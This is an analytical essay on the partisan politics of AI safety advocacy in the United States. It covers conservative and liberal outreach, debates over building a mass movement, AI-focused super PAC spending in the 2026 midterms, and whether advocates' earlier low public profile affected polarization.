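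### Messengers for each party

In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor who has warned about AI for years, spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including Trump administration staff, and the speakers included senators and senior officials. Miller thought that most people in AI safety leaned left and were ignoring potential allies in the Republican Party, which held the White House and both houses of Congress.

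Miller told the audience that superintelligence would ruin five things they cared about: human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He said little about extinction because he had found that many people dismiss it as remote, and he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He argued that conservatives who wanted strong borders against foreigners should also want them against billions of artificial minds that would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate. A LessWrong commenter had proposed nearly the same comparison in 2023. Miller ended by calling for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence and a campaign to stigmatize the people building it.

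Miller judged the talk a success because it led to good questions and interviews with conservative media. When he posted the text online, the AI safety community's reaction was more mixed. One commenter had expected to agree with it, but found that Miller introduced AI risk as a nonpartisan issue and then described AI as something that liberal atheists in San Francisco were inflicting on conservatives. Liberals who heard this might support AI because conservatives hated it.

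The same commenter suggested Miller could instead have told conservatives that chatbot relationships had become so worrying that even liberals were concerned, and that the two sides agreed on this issue. They would still hear about a threat to marriage, but would also learn that opposing it was not partisan. The commenter also thought some of Miller's claims were unfair, including the claim that the big AI companies wanted people to have their most important relationships with AI. In the commenter's view, that might be true of one or two companies but not of the industry.

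Miller replied that he was trying to avoid making AI safety a left-wing or right-wing cause. He would give each side arguments that suited its values, talking to liberals about inequality, for example. This is reasonable if each audience hears only its own version, but he posted the conservative version where liberals could read it, and some did. Others objected that he had listed rationalists, the community around LessWrong, among the enemies of religion, and that he wanted to stigmatize everyone associated with building superintelligence, which might include people working to make it safe.

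In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked people from both parties to sign a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, as well as the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Conservatives and liberals who looked up the statement would each find a familiar name and no insults to their own side.

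Bannon's and Rice's signatures are evidence that the idea was not yet tied to either party. They are weaker evidence of what politicians would do, since neither signatory was in office and signing a short statement is a much smaller commitment than voting for a law. In Britain, more than 100 politicians have similarly signed ControlAI's own statement on extinction risk.

Advocates seem to have picked their messengers mostly by intuition. No survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the same AI warning from a Republican and a Democrat, or compared conservative and liberal framings of AI risk. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment varied the content of AI policies but not who proposed them. The best evidence for using surprising messengers comes from Kahan's work on the HPV vaccine, which found that people were less divided when experts argued against the side suggested by the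 experts' own apparent values. The effect could easily be different for AI, because most people had firmer views about vaccines and teenage sex than they have about superintelligence.

Money was another obstacle to recruiting conservatives. Good Ventures, the foundation that provided most of the money Open Philanthropy directed, had indicated that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy work. Luke Muehlhauser, who by then worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, said this should hardly affect anyone's plans. His team had looked for such projects for years and could find other donors for good ones, but there were few.

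Critics answered that Open Philanthropy had partly caused the shortage, because people would be less likely to start a conservative AI safety group if they knew the field's largest funder wouldn't support it. One critic, who had worked on AI policy, suggested asking what share of a "bipartisan" group's staff is Republican. If nine in ten are Democrats, the group may have few Republican contacts and little grasp of what Republicans want. The two explanations for the shortage are hard to separate, because outsiders can't count the groups that people would have started if funding had been available.

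### Distance from AI ethics

A post on the EA Forum about preventing a party split recommended a neutral relationship with the AI ethics community. It advised AI safety people not to form a single movement with that community, because voters associate work on bias with the left, but also not to appear to oppose it or compete with it for attention. The post's author claimed no expertise in polarization and had used language models to find and summarize research.

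The post borrows a model from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in which a small set of officials, committees and interest groups usually handles a policy and adjusts it a little at a time. A disaster, a change in how the press describes the problem or a push from activists can move the policy into general politics, where sudden large changes become possible. The post's example is gun control, which was mainly a matter of crime prevention until the 1970s. In 1977 activists took over the National Rifle Association's convention and turned an organization of hunters and marksmen towards defending the right to bear arms. States later passed much more extreme laws in both directions.

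Much of the post's other advice would keep AI safety among experts for longer. AI companies would report accidents to a confidential database, as pilots report near misses, and experts and some ordinary citizens would discuss standards before the political parties took positions. Journalists on the left and right would get early access to new findings. This advice comes close to the old low-profile norm, but the post's author also wanted the public to hear about real cases of AI misbehaving.

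Biden's executive order, which put safety rules and racial equity in the same document, is the obvious reason to keep some distance from AI ethics. But a neutral relationship has drawbacks too. Another EA Forum user saw signs that people in AI ethics were starting to share some worries about AI safety, while people in AI safety were taking social harms more seriously. If companies and governments both wanted faster development, the two communities might need each other. They can probably support the same bill without merging.

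### Whether to build a movement

Many advocates thought this caution left AI safety too small to win anything. When protesters marched on AI companies' offices in San Francisco in March 2026 to demand a stop to the AI race, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. Transformer described them as mostly men and nearly all white. In a 2025 poll, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

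Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He sees these issues as symptoms of the problem that worries AI safety people, which is that a few unaccountable executives control a powerful technology. John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns on extinction risk, also wants to recruit people through the worries they already have, which he calls "side roads".

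Some advocates want a coalition with a clearer political leaning. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests meeting people in unions, churches and No Kings, a protest movement against Trump. Some LessWrong users thought that avoiding the left had been a historic mistake. They argued that people who joined AI companies hoping to make the technology safe had helped those companies race, and that people with a left-wing suspicion of profit would have been less willing to join. One reply was that most of the left thinks AI is a scam, and that a movement will struggle to explain why AI might kill everyone if its allies don't believe the technology works.

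*A political movement will save us from extinction*, by the founder of the group Sapiens First, calls for a populist movement whose members tolerate allies they find uncomfortable. A populist message about selfish elites might appeal to parts of the right that dislike environmentalists. In a LessWrong discussion of the idea, one person warned that it could put liberals off, but another wondered whether it would, given how liberals respond to Sanders.

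These proposals differ on whether a party split is worth accepting. A reader commenting on Transformer objected that a purely left-wing movement would not sway a right-wing administration. The commenter cited Republican Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land, where opposition from Trump's supporters had been crucial.

The first reason for restraint given in the essay *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* is the old fear that the issue will split the parties. One danger of such a split, according to the essay, is that the party in favour of safety would probably neglect any risk that does not fit its ideology. The essay adds that most people don't care about remote dangers, and that lobbying officials is faster than changing millions of minds.

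It also answers the objection that politicians ignore problems voters don't care about. It notes that officials have dealt with biological weapons and asteroids without popular demand, and that public pressure had little to do with Biden's executive order or the export controls on advanced chips. The executive order is a weak example, since Trump revoked it. Asteroids are not a close comparison to AI, because no industry makes money from them.

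The essay concedes that AI had already become politicized even though AI safety people had done little to cause it, and suggests that a few people arguing online may be enough to make politicians take sides. This considerably weakens its main reason for restraint. If the subject becomes partisan anyway, restraint helps only to the extent that public campaigns would make things worse, which the essay presents as possible but does not show.

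*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, relies much less on polarization. Leicht thinks a movement needs demands that stay the same for years, whereas useful AI safety policy keeps changing. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would already be demanding something unworkable. He also thinks members need to see progress. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the results to decide when to switch from seatbelts to speed limits, but nobody can measure how much closer or further away extinction is. Leicht expects that people who joined because they dislike big technology companies would take over the movement, and that preventing extinction would drop off its list of demands.

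His other worry is that organizers would undermine existing support. He thinks 99 senators voted against the ban on state AI laws in 2025 partly because they believed the opposition to it was genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year organizing populist conservatives, supporters of the ban could have called the protests fake. He prefers several narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists, workers or parents. One model is Encode, a youth organization that has had some success with laws against sexual images of children.

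Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes efforts that already had little connection to one another. Hollywood writers had gone on strike over AI clauses, towns were protesting against data centers, and researchers were writing reports about superintelligence. Leicht would leave these efforts separate, while Sherman complains that AI safety is fragmented and wants to connect its parts.

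Sherman's career supports Leicht's side. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the man police arrested had posted in a chat group run by the protest organization PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack, but Leicht had predicted that opponents would use a movement's worst members against everyone who works on AI safety. McCoy and Sherman could reply that angry people without an organization have fewer peaceful ways to act.

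### What caution achieved

Muehlhauser has made the most concrete case for quiet work. In 2025 he wrote that most progress on the worst AI risks had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, AI companies' own safety policies and export controls on chips. He wrote that splashy public arguments had played a small part, although writings about AI risk had inspired many of the people involved.

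Muehlhauser thought that people who expected superintelligence to kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly", because the biggest barrier to action was a lack of political will. But he doubted how much public argument could achieve while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. He didn't mention polarization in this argument, so someone could accept it and still think the fear of a party split was exaggerated.

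His list has some weaknesses as evidence. Open Philanthropy had paid for a lot of quiet work, so he was partly assessing his own side's record. A company can drop its safety policy when it becomes expensive, and export controls on China passed easily because both parties supported them for other reasons.

The critic who suggested counting Republican staff thought that Open Philanthropy's caution had left it in a "lose-lose" position. It had avoided funding people who might say strange or controversial things, but many journalists and policy people distrusted it anyway. It also had much less influence than its money should have given it. The critic claimed that it had discouraged people from explaining the dangers plainly to policymakers, usually because they seemed too inexperienced. Some prominent warnings, such as the 2023 statement on extinction, might never have appeared if their organizers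 had needed its approval.

A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley saw effective altruists as almost as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thought they were "the devil". Being unpopular with both sides is nonpartisan in a sense, but it doesn't help win votes for a bill. A survey of 17 prominent people in AI safety, conducted in about 2024, found that they considered insularity one of the field's biggest mistakes.

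Even this critic credited Open Philanthropy with building the field and launching the careers of some influential policy people, especially in Britain, and acknowledged that its caution may sometimes have prevented harm. The failures of that caution are easier to see than its successes, because nobody can observe the embarrassing campaigns it stopped.

### Separate committees for Democrats and Republicans

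In 2026, opponents and supporters of AI safeguards used super PACs to try to help candidates in both parties. These committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates' campaigns.

The largest group on the industry's side was Leading the Future, which wants one light set of national rules in place of state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The main group that wanted stricter rules was Public First, founded by two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. By the end of June its non-profit arm said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).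 Anthropic had given $20 million by then, and Gage puts its donations at $40 million by early November.

The Leading the Future network had Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and the Public First network had Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Leading the Future took the idea of separate party committees from the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). It also hired one Republican and one Democratic strategist to run the network. In the second quarter of 2026, it gave its two party committees exactly $10 million each, according to *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026).

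The most likely reason for separate committees is that primary voters distrust help from the other party. A Republican candidate does not want an opponent to point out that the people paying for her advertisements are also electing Democrats. Candidates from the two parties also need different advertisements. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, sometimes without mentioning AI. The group backed Chris Gober, a Trump ally, for a House seat in Texas, and an immigration advertisement that suited his voters would probably have hurt a Democrat.

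Both sides also needed votes from both parties in Congress. According to Gage, Public First believes both parties have to take responsibility for the issue. The industry wanted Congress to override state laws, which would take 60 votes in the Senate.

The arrangement makes it harder for voters to see who is paying. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology companies, notes that passing money through several committees and a non-profit obscures where it came from. Leading the Future's spending was less balanced than its two transfers suggest. By July it had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, but also $8 million attacking Democrats and nothing attacking Republicans.

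That $8 million matches what the group spent against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent $15 million to help him. He lost in June. This was the biggest fight over AI in the election, and because it took place in a Democratic primary, it gave voters no reason to connect either side with a party.

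The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### How much the two sides spent

Gage puts independent expenditures at $44.4 million for AI safety and populist groups and $27.9 million for the industry's side, using figures from Transformer's tracker. Independent expenditures are spending on advertising and similar activities that openly support or oppose a candidate. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, software updates the tracker from official filings every six hours. News reports published after the election give different totals, and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, gives a separate figure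 for the primaries.

| Source | Industry side | Safety and populist side | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, earlier in 2026 | $8.15 million | $3.56 million | All AI-focused super PACs |
| Citation Needed, July | $24.7 million | – | Leading the Future's network only |
| Gage, 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | All AI-focused super PACs, from the tracker |
| UA.News, after the election | $27.38 million | – | Leading the Future, primaries only |
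| NDTV Profit, after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million | Leading the Future and Public First only |

The industry's total of $27.9 million is probably too low. If Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, that leaves only about $500,000 for all other races and pro-industry groups. Leading the Future spent more than that on two House candidates in the general election, and a separate group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates. The larger totals may include overheads, state elections and advertisements that did not openly support a candidate. Public First calculated its $63 million total itself.

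All the totals show that the groups favouring stricter rules started well behind the industry's groups but had outspent them by the end. Both sides spent little by the standards of the election. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### What the money bought

Leading the Future and Public First can each claim to have won, depending on how one counts. NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed were elected to Congress, with two races undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of the 41 ran in safe seats and would have won anyway. By Gage's count, Leading the Future chose to enter three competitive general elections, for the Senate in South Carolina and for House seats in Montana and North Carolina, and the Republicans it backed lost all three.

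Public First's results differed sharply by party. Among the Democrats it supported in the general election, Manny Rutinel, Scott Wiener, Bob Brooks and Brian Poindexter won. Of the five Republicans Gage names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so the results are weak evidence of whether voters liked Republicans who favoured AI safeguards. But the network's new allies in Congress are mostly Democrats, despite its efforts to recruit in both parties.

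In one Florida district, Leading the Future, which the industry funds, supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. If AI had already been an ordinary party issue, the industry's money would have gone to the Republican and Public First's to the Democrat.

Two newer groups had at least partly given up on this kind of balance. Tomorrow Together, led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, wanted Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry. It opposed six candidates, all Republicans, and all six lost. Guardrails Alliance, whose donors included AI industry employees and teachers' unions, opposed four Republicans and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California, and all five lost. Gage counts eleven successes out of eleven, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted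 of Ohio, so ten candidates lost. She warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

An Intercept analysis published days before the election, and reported by HR NEWS, found that the two largest networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. A nonpartisan group has good reason to spend early, because in a primary it can reward or punish a candidate without helping either party, while in a general election it has to pick one.

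Winning candidates did not always do what their supporters wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told people who wanted AI regulation to build a broad coalition, because no bill could pass without 60 votes in the Senate. AI safety advocates had made the same argument for years. But a bipartisan coalition would probably have to give the industry something, and prominent AI safety groups had already rejected one draft bill over such a concession. Leicht's *The Flood* describes the bill, which came from Trahan and Obernolte, the House sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. It would have written the strongest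 state rules for advanced AI into federal law and made them easier to enforce, but in return it would have overridden many of the states' own laws on AI development.

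## Whether the low profile prevented, delayed or worsened the split

Trahan and Obernolte's draft bill had one sponsor from each party, which is roughly what people who feared polarization before 2023 had hoped for. It is much less clear whether keeping quiet about AI risk helped produce this. The low-profile norm could have prevented a party split over AI risk, delayed one, made no difference or done harm.

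### What each hypothesis predicts

If silence prevented a split, the parties should keep agreeing about AI risk even now that AI is prominent. Voters' similar answers about safeguards fit this, as do the jointly sponsored bills. Events in the days after the midterms fit it less well. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, wanted her party to start the new Congress with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus agreed. Trump declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", his administration's name for AI. A few online posts don't commit either party, but they are party cues, and they concern much more than data centers.

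If the low profile only delayed a split, the parties should have taken sides soon after AI risk drew wide attention, but not before. Trump's promise to cancel Biden's executive order on AI fits this timing, since it came about a year after ChatGPT's release.

If silence made no difference, politicians' interest in AI should follow what companies release and build, regardless of what AI safety people say. In 2026 it mostly did. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organizing against data centers, and none were protesting AI in the abstract. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election advertisements about data centers. That is more than twice Gage's count of independent spending by all the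 AI super PACs.

The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) describes the local votes on data centers as the closest AI came to being on the ballot, though 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio. *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) adds that AI may not appear under its own name in polls about voters' priorities. People may instead say that they worry about jobs, inequality or the power of technology companies. AI safety people could not have kept these votes and worries quiet by avoiding journalists. But the votes and worries explain where the attention came from better than they explain who took which side, because voters can reject a data center without having a view on human extinction from AI.

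If silence did harm, advocates should have had little public support and few Republican allies when party leaders took positions. There is some evidence of both. Transformer quotes a report by Social Change Lab that called most AI safety advocacy "insider-focused" and disconnected from the wider public. Alfour (2026) says in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most policymakers had never heard of extinction risk from AI. He devised ControlAI's plan for approaching them, so he has an interest in this diagnosis, but it is plausible.

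*Making a conservative case for alignment*, a detailed appeal for outreach to the right, appeared only in November 2024, after Trump had won. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht thinks that was about the worst time to start such outreach. Groups that had spent years combining calls for regulation with left-of-center values suddenly adopted conservative language, and he expects the people now in power to see through it.

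AI safety advocates gained Republican allies in 2025 anyway. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, opponents of the proposed ban on state AI laws ranged from Bernie Sanders and union leaders to religious conservatives, Steve Bannon and the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene. Many conservatives apparently didn't need AI safety advocates to court them for years, although opposing the ban was easier than supporting a licensing law would be.

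The case for harm also combines two failures with different causes. Avoiding the press could explain why few voters were asking for safeguards in 2023, but not why advocates had too few Republican contacts, because advocates can talk quietly to officials of either party.

### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows why postponing a split can be worth less than it seems. Suppose the yearly chance that a party split begins is 5% if AI safety people stay silent and 15% if they campaign publicly. The chance of no split after eight years is then 66% (0.95^8) if they stay silent and 27% (0.85^8) if they campaign, a difference of 39 percentage points.

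Then outside events, such as a hugely popular product, raise the yearly chance of a split to 30% whatever advocates do. After four more years, the chance of having avoided a split is multiplied by 0.7^4, or about 0.24, in both cases, which leaves 16% with silence and 7% without it. The chance is still more than twice as high with silence, but the gap has fallen to nine percentage points, and a split is likely either way. Over the whole 12 years, silence adds about three years without a split on average.

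Each hypothesis implies different numbers. The table gives an invented version of all four, with the figure for silence before the figure for publicity.

| Effect of silence | Yearly chance of a split, years 1–8 | Yearly chance, years 9–12 | No split after 8 years | No split after 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented a split | 5% / 15% | 5% / 15% | 66% / 27% | 54% / 14% |
| Postponed one | 5% / 15% | 30% / 30% | 66% / 27% | 16% / 7% |
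| Made no difference | 5% / 5% | 30% / 30% | 66% / 66% | 16% / 16% |
| Did harm | 5% / 15% | 40% / 20% | 66% / 27% | 9% / 11% |

The last row assumes that eight years of public campaigning would have won supporters in both parties, which would have reduced the damage from later outside events. Under that assumption, the entire advantage of staying quiet disappears within four years.

The three extra years are useful only if people use them well or if the later split is milder than an earlier one would have been. The ozone case suggests that both can happen, since DeLay's attack on the CFC ban came too late to undo much. But a later split can be worse, for example if the parties dislike each other more by then.

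### What AI safety people did with the quiet years

In mid-2023 a LessWrong user asked, in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, why people worried about AI had so few plans ready for a public debate. People replied that the community had instead done technical research and put people into government and think tanks. One contributor who worked in Washington knew 10 to 20 people working on AI policy there fairly well and had met perhaps 100 others, most of whom had worked on it since before 2022. The contributor counted limits on China's supply of AI chips among their successes.

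A few of these people reached senior positions. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, co-chaired the task force behind a national AI plan in 2016, founded a think tank in 2018 and later became head of RAND. Toby Ord, another researcher at the institute, wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival. A former colleague thought some people at the United Nations took AI risk seriously in 2023 because they had read it.

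Most of these gains did not depend on keeping AI risk out of public debate. Ord's book publicized AI risk, as did the YouTube channel about AI safety that Rob Miles started in 2017 and the articles that Kelsey Piper wrote for Vox from 2018. Both parties wanted to restrict China's access to chips for their own reasons. Research may have benefited more from the low profile, if Karnofsky was right that alarming publicity would have driven away the AI researchers he hoped to recruit.

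If the low profile brought any benefit that public debate would have prevented, the best candidate is contacts in government. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, describes how advocates in 2023 could frame AI "on a blank piece of paper", using national security arguments with conservatives and other arguments with liberals. Leicht credits this approach with the founding of Britain's AI safety institute and the international summit at Bletchley Park, both under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. If the parties had already been fighting over AI risk for five years, Sunak would probably have had an opinion on it before he met any experts.

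But advocates won Sunak over in 2023, when AI was all over the news. Low public attention had kept politicians' minds open until then, but it had not led them to act. Congress passed no safeguards against an AI catastrophe before ChatGPT. Anyone who believes that famous issues inevitably divide American politicians should see this as the biggest missed opportunity of the quiet years, because a bill would have been easiest to pass while the issue was obscure.

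There may not have been much to put in such a bill. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion had long expected AI risk to become mainstream, but was surprised by how suddenly it happened and wished people had prepared more "huge asks". Another replied that no one could tell beforehand which policies to ask for, and that plans would have gone out of date every couple of years.

They also missed a chance to prepare for a conflict that some of them foresaw. In about 2019, staff at the Future of Humanity Institute discussed the growing hostility between AI ethics and AI safety. One of them thought it could escalate sharply when worries about AI went mainstream. This contributor suggested that each side attend the other's conferences and explain its concerns in the other's language, but nobody had time. The institute had dozens of neglected topics like this, which together received an estimated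 fifth of one junior person's working hours. Even in hindsight, the contributor thought that Ord's book had been a better use of time.

The low-profile norm sometimes discouraged preparation as well. In mid-2022 a contest offered prizes for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk. LessWrong users objected that it was too much like political advocacy, and one of the organizers thought norms of this kind discouraged people who wanted to do such work. Others prepared anyway. A contributor from the Center for AI Safety moved from technical work towards outreach during 2022, expecting interest to surge soon. In May 2023 the Center published the one-sentence statement on extinction.

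### Whether AI will join existing divisions

In *AIPolitics 19*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders argues that AI will activate existing divisions among American voters rather than create a new one. He calls this the absorption thesis, and compares AI to trade and immigration, which the parties fitted into their existing coalitions. If he is right, AI safety people's communication strategy matters little, because voters will judge AI by what they already think of big business, regulation and the other party, whether or not experts keep a low profile.

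The economist Arnold Kling takes a stronger view in *Comments on Kyle Saunders*. He thinks that only college-educated Democrats care much about AI, because it threatens the value of their degrees, and that the activist left has added hostility to AI to its causes. He predicts that the crowd at the 2028 Democratic convention will boo anyone who speaks in favour of AI.

Several findings support the view that AI is being absorbed into existing party divisions. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, finds that beliefs about who wins and loses from AI already polarize voters along party lines. Bloom and Makridis find that Democrats use AI more at work than Republicans do, but that the gap disappears after accounting for education, industry and occupation. Some of the differences between the parties over AI may therefore come from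 the kinds of jobs their supporters hold. Republican politicians have cast doubt on regulation, while Democrats have emphasized consumer protection and corporate power. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Could Drive 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), say this reflects the parties' historical positions on technology.

Saunders limits the thesis to ordinary voters. He thinks AI is a new division among donors, officials and policy experts, and that it cuts across both parties. The technology investor Reid Hoffman and Sanders are on the same side in elections but far apart on AI, while Hawley and Bannon sound like left-wing critics of the industry. The absorption thesis is therefore weakest for the officials who vote on AI safeguards.

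Views of AI are also easily confused with views of AI risk. Saunders puts Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, among the pro-AI Democrats. A politician can evidently like the technology and still want strict rules for the most dangerous systems, so even a complete party split over whether AI is good would not determine how the parties vote on safeguards.

The opposing view is that the parties' sides depend on who first raises the issue and what remedies they propose. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that either party could in theory have become pro-AI or anti-AI, because each could appeal to AI's benefits for national power or to its effects on work. As recently as 2023, Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters. If a Republican president had issued the first major rules for advanced AI and justified them by national security instead of racial equity, the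 parties' positions on AI might be quite different today.

This disagreement resembles an older one about how voters come to match their parties. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued that party leaders took opposite sides on race after 1964 and voters followed. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz later argued that voters also moved on their own, once the leaders' positions were clear enough to show them which party matched their beliefs. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, notes that the two accounts imply different outcomes for AI. If leaders drive the process, the few people who brief them early could have a large effect. If voters' existing beliefs drive it, silence or clever messengers will not change the parties' sides for long.

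The main weakness of the absorption thesis is that it fits almost any result. If Republicans had become the cautious party, people could have attributed this to conservatives' distrust of Silicon Valley. Saunders concedes that a theory isn't worth much if it can fit every outcome.

Silence could still be useful if the thesis is true. Some people in AI safety expect AI to become partisan by 2028 whatever anyone in the field does, because it will be so prominent. They conclude that advocates should try to keep attention low for a while longer and pass laws quietly in the meantime.

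### Why the question resists proof

There is only one history to learn from, and in it AI safety advocates did not campaign on television from 2015. In the table of invented figures, the chance of no split after eight years of silence is 66% in every row, so the calm before 2023 fits all four hypotheses equally well. The hypotheses that silence postponed a split and that it made no difference also have the same figure after 12 years of silence. Those two differ only in what would have happened with publicity, which we cannot observe.

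The available comparisons are poor. The HPV and hepatitis B vaccines differed in more than publicity. State bills on insurance and facial recognition show what happened when campaigners spoke up early, but those bills concerned AI ethics rather than AI risk, and the parties already disagreed about some of those subjects.

It is also unclear what effect publicity would have had. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion pointed out that Americans had long cared far more about the economy and health care than about dangerous AI. A public campaign in 2016 might have interested no one, and so neither divided the parties nor won supporters for safeguards. AI risk was also never entirely absent from public debate, since Musk and Hawking had made headlines with their warnings years before ChatGPT.

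People also had other reasons to stay quiet, which makes the effect of the fear of polarization harder to judge. Some contributors to the 2023 discussion recalled that there were too few people to do outreach. Others recalled a common belief that one programmer or a small team would build advanced AI in secret, so voters and regulators would hardly matter. According to Transformer, people in AI safety also worried that a focus on everyday concerns would push extinction out of legislation. The fear of polarization made no difference to anyone who would have stayed quiet for these reasons alone. So even if the silence protected AI risk from party politics for years, the fear may not have been the cause.

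The claim that insiders provoked Republicans by working through Biden also depends on a guess about what Republicans would have done if Biden had issued an order anyway, while AI safety people campaigned in public or worked only on a bipartisan basis.

### Observations that would shift the odds

Votes in the next Congress will be the most useful evidence. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as bipartisan proposals. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the election that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats, so they would still need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If Republicans keep supporting such a bill through a long, well-publicized debate, it will be more likely that the split was avoidable or will stay mild.

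If Republican sponsors abandon an unchanged bill as it becomes well known, that would suggest that publicity itself divides politicians and that the earlier low profile may have delayed a split. If they abandon it because of what it would cost AI companies, before most voters have heard of it, the low profile probably never made much difference.

The presidential primaries will test the absorption thesis. Leicht expects candidates to start using AI as an issue against rivals in their own parties from late 2027, and thinks left-wing Democrats could use it against moderates such as Newsom. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) reports that Hawley, a possible challenger to Vance, backed a national moratorium on data centers the day after the election. Serious fights over AI in both primaries would count against Kling's view that only Democrats feel strongly about it. An NBC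 News exit poll reported by MeriTalk gives Kling some support: 65% of Democrats but only 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Saunders thinks AI could become a new dividing line among voters if unemployment rises by about two points and people clearly blame AI, or if the revolt against data centers keeps spreading. If either happens and voters still haven't sorted themselves by their views of AI within an election or two, he would conclude that the division was only a quarrel among donors. If a Democrat takes office in 2029 and Republicans become the more worried party again, voters' positions probably depend more on who is in power than on anything advocates told them.

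Advocates could also create part of the missing comparison. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it by 2026, compared with a handful in early 2023. A group that planned to brief the more than 490 others could do so in random order, then compare what Republicans and Democrats said and how they voted before and after their briefings. The results would not show what effect silence had before 2023, but they would show whether early, private contact makes legislators less likely to follow their party's line.
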